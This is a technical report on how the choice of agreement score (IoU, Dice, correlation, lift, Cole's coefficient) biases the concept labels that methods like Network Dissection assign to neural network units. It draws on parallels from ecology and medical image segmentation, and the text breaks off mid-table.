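# How the choice of agreement metric shapes which concepts interpretability methods report

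## How a unit is matched to a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers during training, so much of interpretability research tries to work them out afterwards. One common method compares a unit, which is any part of the network that gives one number per input or per location in an input, with a list of concepts. Concepts are human-understandable labels, such as "dog" or "grey", that are present or absent at each input, pixel or token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers record where the unit is active and where each concept is present, then report the concept that agrees best with the unit. The unit may be a neuron, a channel of an image network, a direction in a layer's activation space, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network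 trained to split a layer's activity into simpler parts.

Finding the concept that best agrees with a unit requires a formula for agreement, and researchers use many. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts evaluation methods from 19 earlier studies into a single framework. Nearly all of these methods use a function to compare a list of numbers for the unit's activity with a list for the concept's presence. The studies used widely different functions, often without explaining why they chose them. The choice matters because two functions can lead to different labels for the same unit.

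### Network Dissection, step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure from which much of this work descends, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still describes it as pioneering. The procedure applies to convolutional networks, image networks in which each unit is a small filter applied at every position in the picture.

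In an earlier method, described in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed online workers the 60 image segments that activated a unit most strongly. The workers named the common theme and marked the segments that did not fit it. This works, but someone has to look at every unit, and large networks have thousands. Network Dissection replaces the workers with a labelled dataset.

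The dataset is Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled". It combines about 60,000 images from five collections, with six kinds of label.

| Kind of label | Concepts | Average images per concept | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Marked pixels |
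| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Marked pixels |

The counts add up to 1,376, more than the 1,197 concepts the team reports, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. Software labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. Labels can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The concepts vary greatly in prevalence, the share of all scored locations where a concept is present, and prevalence affects the scores a concept can reach.

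With the dataset in place, the procedure for one unit runs as follows.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that gives the strength of the filter's response at each position. In AlexNet, an early and much-studied image network, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 13 by 13.
2. Pool the unit's numbers from all positions in all images, and find the value that only the top 0.5% exceed. This value is the unit's own threshold.
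3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours. Mark every pixel at or above the threshold as active. The result is the unit's mask, a yes/no map of where it is active.
4. Take a concept's mask and count the pixels where both masks are on, then the pixels where at least one is on. Add up each count over the images and divide the first total by the second. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. Repeat for every concept.
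5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for the concept.

Step 2 gives every unit roughly the same activation rate, which is the share of all scored locations where the unit counts as active. The 0.5% cutoff is a choice, and a different cutoff can change the unit's label.

In step 4, the team added up the counts for each concept only over images with at least one label of the same category. They did this because the five source collections have different kinds of label, so most kinds are missing from some of the images. A photograph without texture labels may still show stripes, and it would be unfair to count a stripe unit's response there as an error. IoU with "striped" therefore comes from the images that have texture labels, and IoU with "dog" from those that have object labels. Step 5 then ranks the two numbers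 against each other, although they come from different sets of images.

The cut-off of 0.04 looks low beside the 1.0 of a perfect match, and the method's scores are low in general. For five objects (house, dog, train, plant and airplane), Bau and colleagues displayed the two best-matching units in each of three networks. The IoUs ranged from 0.058, for a train unit in VGG-16, to 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet-152. They defend the cut-off by noting that moving it changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. This justifies using the cut-off to compare networks, but it does not establish that a unit with an IoU of 0.05 deserves its label.

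The method can also only return labels that are in Broden, so a unit that responds to something else gets the nearest available label or a low score. For one AlexNet unit, human annotators wrote "windows" and the method returned the texture "chequered"; for another, they wrote "horizontal lines" and it returned "crosswalk".

Researchers have since changed most parts of the procedure, but all the work described here still gives each unit the label with the highest IoU. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set the threshold at the top 1% of activations, replaced the human annotations with the output of a segmentation network (a model that assigns concepts to pixels), and scored 1,825 concepts. Later work allows labels that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", so that a unit might receive "(cat or car) and white".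 In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) found that the usual shortcut for searching these combinations misses the best one in 10–40% of cases when concepts overlap. They still give the top 0.5% as the common activation threshold.

### The scores

Once unit and concept are both yes/no masks, every scored location falls into one of four cells.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
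|---|---|---|
| **Unit active** | both | unit only |
| **Unit inactive** | concept only | neither |

The common scores are different ways of combining the four counts.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| IoU | both / (both + unit only + concept only) |
| Dice, also called F1 | 2 × both / (2 × both + unit only + concept only) |
| Explained share | both / (both + unit only) |
| Detected share | both / (both + concept only) |
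| Accuracy | (both + neither) / all four cells |

Explained share is the part of the unit's activity that falls on the concept. Detected share is the part of the concept on which the unit is active. IoU depends on these two alone, since dividing its formula through by "both" gives

1 / IoU = 1 / explained share + 1 / detected share − 1.

IoU therefore can never exceed the smaller of the two shares. For example, a hypothetical unit with an explained share of 0.9 and a detected share of 0.1 has an IoU of just under 0.1.

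Dice is the harmonic mean of the same two shares and equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). This expression rises whenever IoU rises, so Dice and IoU always rank pairs of masks in the same order, as Oikarinen and colleagues prove, but their values differ. For example, an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to a Dice of about 0.077.

Accuracy is the only score in the table that counts the "neither" cell as agreement. When the unit and the concept are both rare, that cell is very large, so accuracy can be high even if the two never overlap.

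Correlation, in the usual sense of Pearson correlation, also draws on all four cells, but it corrects for how common the unit's activity and the concept are. Write *a* for the activation rate, *c* for the prevalence and *b* for the share of locations in the "both" cell. For two yes/no masks the correlation is then

(*b* − *ac*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *c*(1 − *c*)).

The product *ac* is the overlap expected if the unit and the concept are unrelated, so correlation's chance level, the score expected of an unrelated pair, is zero. Correlation does not require a threshold, so researchers can compute it from the unit's raw activity and preserve the difference between weak and strong responses.

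AUROC and AUPRC also keep that difference. Both treat one side of the comparison as the ground truth, which labels each case positive or negative, and the other side as a score that ranks the cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random scores give 0.5 on average. If the ground truth is the concept "dog", AUROC is the chance that an image with a dog activates the unit more strongly than an image without one.

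AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as a decision threshold moves down the ranking. Precision is the share of cases above the threshold that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that are above it. AUC and AUPRC both generally change if the unit and the concept swap roles. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's thresholded activity as the truth in their standard versions. They call the versions that treat the concept as the truth "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC".

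### Why "precision" and "recall" trade places

The same swap makes precision and recall ambiguous. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the predictions catch, so both depend on which variable is treated as the prediction and which as the truth.

A unit can be treated as a classifier that predicts the concept, in which case precision is the explained share. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues do this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), where they train small classifiers on a few neurons of a language model. Zhou and colleagues (2014) in effect did the same when they measured a unit's "precision" as the share of its top images that fit its label.

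One can equally treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so that "this neuron responds to years" predicts activity on "1959" and none on "pizza". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) take this view in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, so what they call precision is the detected share. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use another pair of names instead of "precision" and "recall" in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*.

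| Work | Name for explained share | Name for detected share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2014) | precision | not measured |
| Gurnee and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Huang and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | activation coverage | detection accuracy |

Both conventions are valid, and Oikarinen and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary, but a reader who assumes a different convention from the one a paper uses will misread its results. Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, and report an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. On the classifier reading, this would mean that 64% of the neurons' activity falls on the concept. In fact, 50% does, and 64% is the share of the concept's appearances on which the neuron is active.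 Wherever the direction matters, the rest of this report uses "explained share" for the share of a neuron's activity that falls on the concept and "detected share" for the share of the concept's appearances on which the neuron is active.

Comparing the two shares also indicates how a label is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a low explained share with a high detected share suggests that the concept is too narrow or that the unit responds to several unrelated things. The opposite pattern suggests that the concept is too broad. For example, a neuron that responds only to French nouns would have a high explained share and a low detected share when tested against "French text".

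### Six animals and a "pet" unit

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the effect of the score with a small example that has six pictures and four candidate labels. The pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active only on the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Explained share | Detected share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
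| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" ties with "pet" on explained share, because all of the unit's activity falls on animals and the three animals that leave it inactive don't affect the score. "Dog" and "cat" tie with "pet" on detected share, because the unit is active on every dog and every cat, and its activity on other things doesn't affect the score. Of the three scores, only IoU singles out "pet".

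Accuracy would also pick "pet", which scores 1 against 0.83 for "dog". This works here because the unit is active on half of the inputs. In Broden, units are rarely active and concepts are rarely present, so a good label and a bad one get nearly the same accuracy.

The example also favors IoU because the vocabulary includes the right word, "pet". Real vocabularies are always missing some concepts. Without "pet", explained share would return "animal", detected share would return a tie between "dog" and "cat", and IoU would return "dog". All of these labels are wrong, and because the unit is the same in each case, the choice of score alone determines whether the label is too broad or too narrow.

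### One score, two jobs

Network Dissection uses IoU to choose a unit's label in step 5, then grades that label by comparing the same IoU value with a cut-off of 0.04. The choice depends only on how the concepts rank, whereas the grade depends on the value itself. For example, Dice and IoU always give the same label for the same masks, but a cut-off of 0.04 is almost twice as strict for IoU as for Dice.

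The same unit can score very differently on two metrics. Using the 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues found a unit in VGG-16 whose best label was "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%. They then used the unit to sort images from another dataset into airplanes and everything else, with a single threshold on its peak activation. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on the rest) was 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. IoU here measures how well the active region matches an airplane's outline, while balanced accuracy measures only how well the unit detects that an airplane is in the picture.

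A unit can also have a high explained share and a low IoU. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies. Its explained share is 0.98, which makes it a butterfly detector by the standard of 2014. But the dataset held 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them. Counted over images, the unit's IoU is 59 / 1,242, or just under 0.05.

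They also looked at the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, and none came near the 2014 standard. They conclude that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They grant that this disagreement is partly about the word "detector". The measurements hold however the word is defined, and "monarch butterfly" may well be the best available label for a unit even if it misses most monarch butterflies.

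Human ratings do not remove the problem, because they also amount to a score. To test each label, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and asked whether the label described most of the patches. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) split the last layer's result by kind of label and found that raters accepted 86% of scene labels and 39% of texture labels.

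Oikarinen and colleagues note that these ratings come close to measuring explained share, because raters see only places where the unit is active. Raters would have accepted "animal" as a label for the pet unit. IoU would have revealed that error, but an IoU score such as 0.09 means little without the score of an unrelated concept of the same size for comparison.

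## How concept size and frequency enter the score

Almost every concept shares some pixels with a unit by chance, and concepts that cover more pixels share more. An unrelated concept therefore has an IoU above zero, which we can calculate from the unit's activation rate, *a*, and the concept's prevalence, *c*.

### The score of an unrelated concept

Suppose a concept covers 10% of all pixels and has nothing to do with the unit. About 10% of the unit's activity then falls on the concept, so the explained share equals *c*. By the same reasoning, the unit is active on the concept as often as it is active anywhere else, so the detected share equals *a*. Putting both into the formula that links IoU to the two shares gives

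1 / IoU = 1 / *c* + 1 / *a* − 1, or IoU = *ac* / (*a* + *c* − *ac*).

This is the chance level of IoU. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove that it is the exact average IoU of two independent yes/no lists in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. The paper is about ecology, where researchers ask whether two species live in the same places and call IoU by its older name, the Jaccard index.

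The IoU expected by chance rises with a concept's prevalence. At Network Dissection's usual threshold, *a* is 0.005, so an unrelated concept with a prevalence of 0.001 has a chance IoU of 0.0008, and one with a prevalence of 0.1 has a chance IoU of 0.0048, about six times as much. The rise levels off as the chance IoU approaches its maximum of *a*, which it reaches when the concept covers every pixel. If a unit is unrelated to every concept in the vocabulary, ranking concepts by IoU will therefore tend to return one of the most prevalent. Units in untrained networks, which a later section discusses, are a natural place to look for this effect.

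Ecologists have already run into this problem with the Jaccard index. A standard test compared every result with 0.33, but *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* points out that this is the chance level only if each species occupies half of the sites. Two species that each occupy 80 of 100 sites score 0.67 by chance, and 0.6 if they avoid each other as much as possible. If each occupies 50 sites, a score of 0.6 means that they tend to live together, sharing 37 or 38 sites where chance predicts 25.

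Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, show that the Jaccard index's dependence on prevalence can reverse a scientific conclusion. An earlier study used the Jaccard index to compare the plants of 16 Tuscan islands in two periods and found that more isolated islands had more stable communities, contrary to the standard theory. Mainali and colleagues repeated the analysis with an index based on the odds ratio, which does not depend on prevalence in this way, and found the opposite.

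When a unit is active at only 0.5% of pixels, chance contributes at most 0.005 to the IoU, so the distortion is much smaller in absolute terms. It still matters when the real scores are about that small.

### The highest score a concept can reach

Prevalence also limits how high IoU can be. The overlap of two masks cannot be larger than the smaller mask, so IoU is highest when the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one. It then equals the smaller mask's size divided by the larger mask's size. The table gives this maximum for a unit with an activation rate of 0.005, along with the two shares that an IoU of 0.04 would require.

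| Prevalence | Chance level | Ceiling | Explained share at IoU 0.04 | Detected share at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.0040 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 0.125 | 0.0048 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | out of reach | out of reach |

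Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 therefore admits only concepts with a prevalence between 0.0002 and 0.125. A concept that covers 40% of all pixels cannot pass, even if every active pixel of the unit lies on it. Within this range, a concept as large as the unit's mask passes if it covers 8% of the unit's active pixels, but a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels must cover 81% of the active ones.

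Colours are the concepts most likely to be limited by the ceiling. Broden's eleven colours each cover 9% of pixels on average, and any colour that covers more than an eighth of pixels cannot score high enough to be reported. Bau and colleagues find that colour and texture labels dominate in the early layers of AlexNet, so the ceiling excludes only the most widespread colours.

Large concepts have an advantage when the alignment is weak, because they overlap more with the unit's mask by chance, but a disadvantage when it is strong, because they are so much larger than the mask.

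Correlation has a chance level of zero, but its ceiling depends on the activation rate and the concept's prevalence. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) gives this ceiling as the square root of the ratio of the smaller odds to the larger, where the odds of a share *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). With an activation rate of 0.005, correlation can reach at most 0.21 for a concept with a prevalence of 0.1, and 0.09 for one with a prevalence of 0.4. These ceilings are higher than IoU's, but a reader who expects the best possible match to score 1 will still underrate such labels.

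Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, regard this ceiling as a serious flaw. Their example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The correlation between vaccination and recovery is 0.23, which looks weak, but it could not have exceeded 0.28 with those numbers of vaccinated and recovered patients. The measures they recommend instead include Cole's coefficient. For a positive association, it divides the overlap in excess of chance by the largest excess that the sizes of the two groups allow. Here it is 0.83.

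For labelling units, however, Cole's coefficient would discard useful information about whether a label is too broad or too narrow. It equals 1 whenever one mask lies inside the other, so it gives the "pet" unit in the previous section a perfect score for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Pohle and colleagues note that correlation measures how close two events are to being the same event, which is what matters when judging a classifier. This is also close to what matters for a label, which should be neither broader nor narrower than what the unit responds to.

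The ceiling on IoU becomes a problem when the size of the unit's mask is arbitrary, as in Network Dissection. If a unit responds to everything grey, the 0.5% threshold keeps only its strongest responses. The resulting mask covers far less area than "grey" does, so the concept gets a low IoU even though it describes the unit correctly.

### When a broader label scores higher

The chance level and the ceiling are the two extremes. For the cases in between, Oikarinen and colleagues work out in an appendix how adding random locations to a label affects its score.

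The argument relies only on the definition of IoU. If the label and the unit overlap at *B* locations and their union has *U* locations, IoU is *B* / *U*. Suppose the label is then extended to some new locations.

- If the unit is active at a new location, that location was already in the union and now joins the overlap. *B* goes up by one and *U* stays the same.
- If the unit is inactive there, *U* goes up by one and *B* stays the same.

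Adding *x* active and *y* inactive locations to a label changes its IoU from *B* / *U* to (*B* + *x*) / (*U* + *y*). IoU rises exactly when *x* / *y*, the odds that an added location is active, is greater than the current IoU. F1 rises exactly when the probability that an added location is active is greater than half the current F1.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) gives an older version of the rule, which applies to classifiers. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it gets the highest F1 by marking as positive every case with a probability of at least half the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same condition by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

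Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by marking everything as positive. Likewise, if no concept in the vocabulary is related to a unit, the label with the highest expected IoU is one that covers every pixel.

The threshold also moves with the label's score. Suppose a unit is active on 10% of some region, so the odds of activation there are 0.11. Adding that region raises the score of a label with an IoU of 0.05 but lowers the score of one with an IoU of 0.3.

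If the locations added to a label are random and the activation rate is 0.005, the odds that an added location is active are also about 0.005. Adding random locations therefore raises the IoU only for labels whose IoU is below about 0.005, an eighth of Network Dissection's cut-off.

This helps to explain why IoU does well in a test that Oikarinen and colleagues designed to detect a preference for overly broad labels. They take the correct or best concept for a unit, double its size by adding random inputs, and check whether the score falls. For an idealised unit that matches its concept perfectly, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, whether the unit is active on half of all inputs or on one in 10,000. For real units, IoU fell in 99.8% of cases on average. But because the test starts from the best available label, it provides little evidence about how IoU scores labels that barely beat chance.

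The range is wider for real concepts than for random additions. Suppose that "lamp" has an IoU of 0.03 for a unit that is also active on 4% of the pixels labelled "table". The odds that the unit is active on a table pixel are 0.042. This is higher than 0.03, so "lamp or table" scores higher than "lamp", even though the unit is inactive on 96% of table pixels. If "lamp" had an IoU of 0.3, adding "table" would lower the score. Methods that search for combined labels, such as those La Rosa and Gilpin study, should therefore be most likely to attach loosely related concepts to the units with the lowest scores.

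### An example with "grey" and "lamp"

In this invented example, a dataset has 1,000,000 locations, and a unit is active at 5,000 of them. Two concepts are candidates for the unit's label.

| | Grey | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Locations covered | 400,000 | 500 |
| Overlap with the unit | 2,200 | 25 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Explained share | 0.44 | 0.005 |
| Detected share | 0.0055 | 0.05 |
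| IoU | 0.0055 | 0.0046 |
| Chance level of IoU | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Correlation | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The label is "grey" under IoU and "lamp" under correlation. The IoU for "grey" comes almost entirely from the concept's size, since the overlap is only 10% larger than chance would produce. The overlap with "lamp" is ten times larger than chance would produce.

Chung and colleagues propose subtracting the chance level from each IoU. This leaves 0.0005 for "grey" and 0.0041 for "lamp", so the corrected score agrees with correlation. Some recent work on language models makes similar corrections. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) rescales the Jaccard index so that chance agreement scores zero, because large sets can overlap by accident. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) computes a random baseline for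 the overlap between sets of model parameters.

Neither label describes the unit well. "Lamp" accounts for only 0.5% of the unit's activity, and the unit is inactive on 95% of lamp pixels. "Grey" accounts for 44% of the activity, but it would account for 40% by chance. Both labels score far below the cut-off of 0.04, so it is sensible to conclude that the vocabulary has no label for this unit. Studies that report the top-ranked concept for every unit, whatever its score, would still give it one.

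The ranking is fragile. Outside the lamps, the odds that a location is active are 0.0050, which is higher than the IoU of "lamp". By the marginal rule, adding 399,500 random locations to the "lamp" label would therefore raise its IoU from 0.0046 to 0.0050. But if the unit were active on 30 lamp pixels instead of 25, "lamp" would beat "grey" on IoU as well. An unrelated concept can rank first because of its size alone only when its rivals also score below about 0.005.

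IoU and correlation can still disagree about well-aligned labels, but for a different reason. Once accidental overlap is negligible, correlation is roughly the geometric mean of the explained and detected shares. Dice is their harmonic mean, which falls further when one share is much smaller than the other. Consider three concepts that all have an IoU of 0.04 with a unit whose activation rate is 0.005:

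| Prevalence | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

At this level, correlation penalises concepts less than IoU does when their size differs greatly from that of the unit's mask, whether they are larger or smaller. Correlation therefore does not always favour the smaller concept, though "grey" and "lamp" might suggest that it does.

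Cole's coefficient also corrects for prevalence, but it favours "grey", at 0.067, over "lamp", at 0.045. The overlap with "grey" is 200 above chance, out of a possible 3,000, and the overlap with "lamp" is 22.5 above chance, out of a possible 497.5. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, proves that correlation, Dice and several other common scores become the same coefficient once they are rescaled to be 0 at chance and 1 at the ceiling. For positive associations, that coefficient is Cole's. Correcting for chance alone can therefore produce a different label than correcting for both chance and ceiling, even from the same counts.

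### Small and frequent, or large and rare

So far, prevalence has combined a concept's size and frequency. It is the share of images that contain the concept, multiplied by the average share of pixels the concept fills in those images. Because Network Dissection pools its pixel counts across images, the IoU depends only on the totals.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 images with 1,000 pixels each, a light switch occupies 10 pixels in every image, and a beach fills 10 entire images. Each concept covers 10,000 pixels, a prevalence of 0.01. If a unit is active at 5,000 pixels and 1,000 of these fall on the concept, the IoU is 1,000 / 14,000, or about 0.07, for either concept.

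The same total can also come from very different behaviour towards a single concept. The unit might respond to one pixel of every light switch, or it might cover 100 switches completely and miss the other 900. This difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the unit detects light switches, but the pooled IoU is the same in both cases. Correcting for chance does not help, because the activation rate, prevalence and overlap are also the same. Any score that uses only the four pooled counts has this limitation. Scene labels are the extreme case of a concept that is large wherever it appears.

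Prevalence also depends on which images are included. Broden's 47 textures have 140 images each on average, so at most 6,580 of its roughly 60,000 images have a texture label. The average texture would have a prevalence of about 0.002 over the whole dataset, but Network Dissection scores textures only on images that have texture labels, where the average is at least 0.021. With an activation rate of 0.005, this raises the chance level from 0.0016 to 0.0041.

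The activation rate can also differ between categories. The 0.5% threshold applies to the whole dataset, but a unit that responds to stripes is probably active more often in pictures of textures. The chance level and the ceiling therefore vary between categories, even for concepts of the same size.

### Scores that lean towards rare concepts

An obvious way to deal with accidental overlap is to divide by it. The result is called lift:

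lift = *b* / (*ac*),

where *b* is again the share of locations at which the unit is active and the concept is present. Unrelated pairs have a lift of 1. In the example above, "grey" has a lift of 1.1 and "lamp" has a lift of 10. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of lift, so it ranks concepts in the same order.

Lift removes the advantage of large concepts but introduces a bias toward small ones. It equals the detected share divided by *a*, and *a* is the same for all of a unit's concepts. Ranking them by lift therefore gives the same order as ranking them by detected share, which does not distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat" in the example with six animals.

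Rare concepts can also reach higher scores, because lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of *a* and *c*. The maximum is 2.5 for "grey" and 200 for "lamp". *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) measures the effect by varying how common two events are while holding the strength of their association fixed at an odds ratio of 16. At that ratio, the odds of one event are 16 times as high when the other occurs as when it does not.

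| Probability of each event | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.678 |
| 0.2 | 1.642 |
| 0.1 | 2.293 |
| 0.01 | 3.642 |
| 0.001 | 3.958 |

Whether favouring rare concepts is a defect depends on the score's purpose. Williams quotes the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who argued that a coincidence is suspicious only if the events are rare. By that standard, a unit that responds to lamps is more noteworthy than one that responds to grey. But a score meant to find surprising coincidences may not find the best description of a unit. Full mutual information, which averages over all four cells of the table, tends to favour more common events and is highest when both events have a probability of one half.

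Chance also affects the scores of rare concepts more. In *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, Hahsler and Hornik (2008) studied lift in records of what people buy together. If two unrelated products each appear in 1% of 10,000 purchases, they should appear together once on average. They have a 26% chance of appearing together at least twice, which gives a lift of 2 or more. Hahsler and Hornik also simulated 9,715 purchases in which all products were independent. Even after excluding combinations that appeared in less than 0.1% of purchases, they found 50 rules of the form "people who buy this also buy that" with a lift above 2.

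Labelling a unit has the same problem, because the procedure tries more than a thousand concepts and keeps the best. The problem is worse with pixels because neighbouring ones are not independent. The 25 lamp pixels in the example might all belong to one patch in one picture, in which case a single coincidence would account for the lift of 10. Hahsler and Hornik suggest dividing the overlap by a high percentile of what chance would produce, instead of by the average. If the pixels were independent, the 99th percentile for "lamp" would be 7, and its score would fall from 10 to 3.6. Because real pixels come in patches, the percentile would have to come from a simulation that keeps the patches together.

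Some methods compromise between the two biases. Oikarinen and colleagues include a weighted form of PMI, which two earlier labelling methods had used to choose their labels. For yes/no masks it is

log(explained share) − λ × log(*c*),

where λ is a number that the researcher picks. When λ is 0, the ranking is by explained share, which favours common concepts. When λ is 1, the score is ordinary PMI, which favours rare ones. At 0.5, the ranking is the same as by cosine similarity, which for yes/no masks is the geometric mean of the explained and detected shares. In the invented example, "grey" wins for any λ below 0.67 and "lamp" wins for any λ above it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the weighted score passed their tests with some settings and failed with others, and they advise against using it because the right setting is hard to know in advance.

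## What medical image analysis learned about overlap scores

IoU and Dice are also standard scores in medical image segmentation, where programs mark the pixels of a scan that belong to a tumour, lesion or organ. An expert draws a reference mask, the program predicts a mask, and the score measures how well the two agree. Researchers have found many cases in which a single overlap score ranks programs in an order that makes no medical sense, and they have proposed several remedies. Some of these lessons apply to labelling units in a neural network, but a unit differs in important ways from a program that outlines tumours.

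### How the experts reached a consensus

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough catalogue of these problems. Members of the group had earlier counted 97 different scores in about 15 years of biomedical competitions. They then asked the organisers of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their scores. In 24% of the competitions, the reason was common practice. The organisers of three competitions had unknowingly used the same score under two names.

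Researchers can also spread mistakes out of habit. A well-known 2018 competition on outlining cells called the IoU formula "precision", and several influential papers copied the error. Interpretability research has a similar problem with "precision" and "recall".

The group built the catalogue through a Delphi process, in which experts answer a series of surveys and see the combined results between rounds. This one had 62 experts and four surveys. The organisers used the first survey to ask what causes scores to mislead and the second to ask for concrete examples. After collecting more suggestions on social media, they used the third to decide which problems to include and the fourth to approve a classification. The final list has 37 sources of problems in three classes.

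| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of problem | The score measures something other than what the researchers want to know | Counting lesion pixels when the aim is to find every lesion |
| Poor selection | The score is unsuited to the structures, the data or the program's output | Using Dice for very small structures |
| Poor application | A suitable score is computed, combined or reported badly | Averaging over images when some patients have many more images than others |

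### One pixel, large and small

In the best-known example, from *Common limitations of performance metrics in biomedical image analysis* (Reinke and Maier-Hein, 2021), two predictions differ by one pixel. This barely changes Dice on a large structure but changes it a lot on a small one. To use invented numbers, missing one pixel of a 400-pixel structure lowers IoU from 1 to 0.9975, while missing one pixel of a 4-pixel structure lowers it to 0.75.

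An error in position has a similar effect. Suppose a program predicts a square of the right size, *s* pixels wide, but places it one pixel too far to the right. The two squares overlap in *s* − 1 columns and together cover *s* + 1 columns. Every column is *s* pixels high, so

IoU = (*s* − 1) / (*s* + 1).

| Width in pixels | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

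In every row of the table, the program has found the structure and made the same one-pixel error, so this effect is unrelated to the chance level of IoU.

Experts make errors of this size too. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, by Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, compares two annotators whose outlines of a small structure differ only slightly at the edge. The IoU between the two outlines is 0.5, so a program that agreed perfectly with one annotator would score 0.5 against the other.

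Overlap scores also fall less when a mask is too large than when it is too small by the same margin. If the reference is a square 4 pixels wide, a prediction one pixel too small on every side has an IoU of 4/16, or 0.25, while one that is a pixel too large on every side has an IoU of 16/36, or 0.44. Likewise, if two candidate labels for a unit miss the edge of its mask by the same distance, the larger concept gets the higher IoU.

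In *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation*, Taha and Hanbury (2015) explain why scores that depend only on overlap are a problem for small structures. A prediction can easily miss a small structure by more than the structure's own width, which makes the overlap zero. These scores then give the same result whether the prediction is just beside the structure or on the other side of the image. As a rule of thumb, they call a structure small if at least one of its dimensions is less than 5% of the corresponding image dimension, so a lamp post would count as small however tall it is.

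They compared 20 measures and marked which ones suit small structures.

| Verdict for small structures | Measures |
|---|---|
| Not recommended | Dice, IoU, F-measure, true and false positive rates, true and false negative rates, Rand index, adjusted Rand index, mutual information, variation of information, kappa, AUC |
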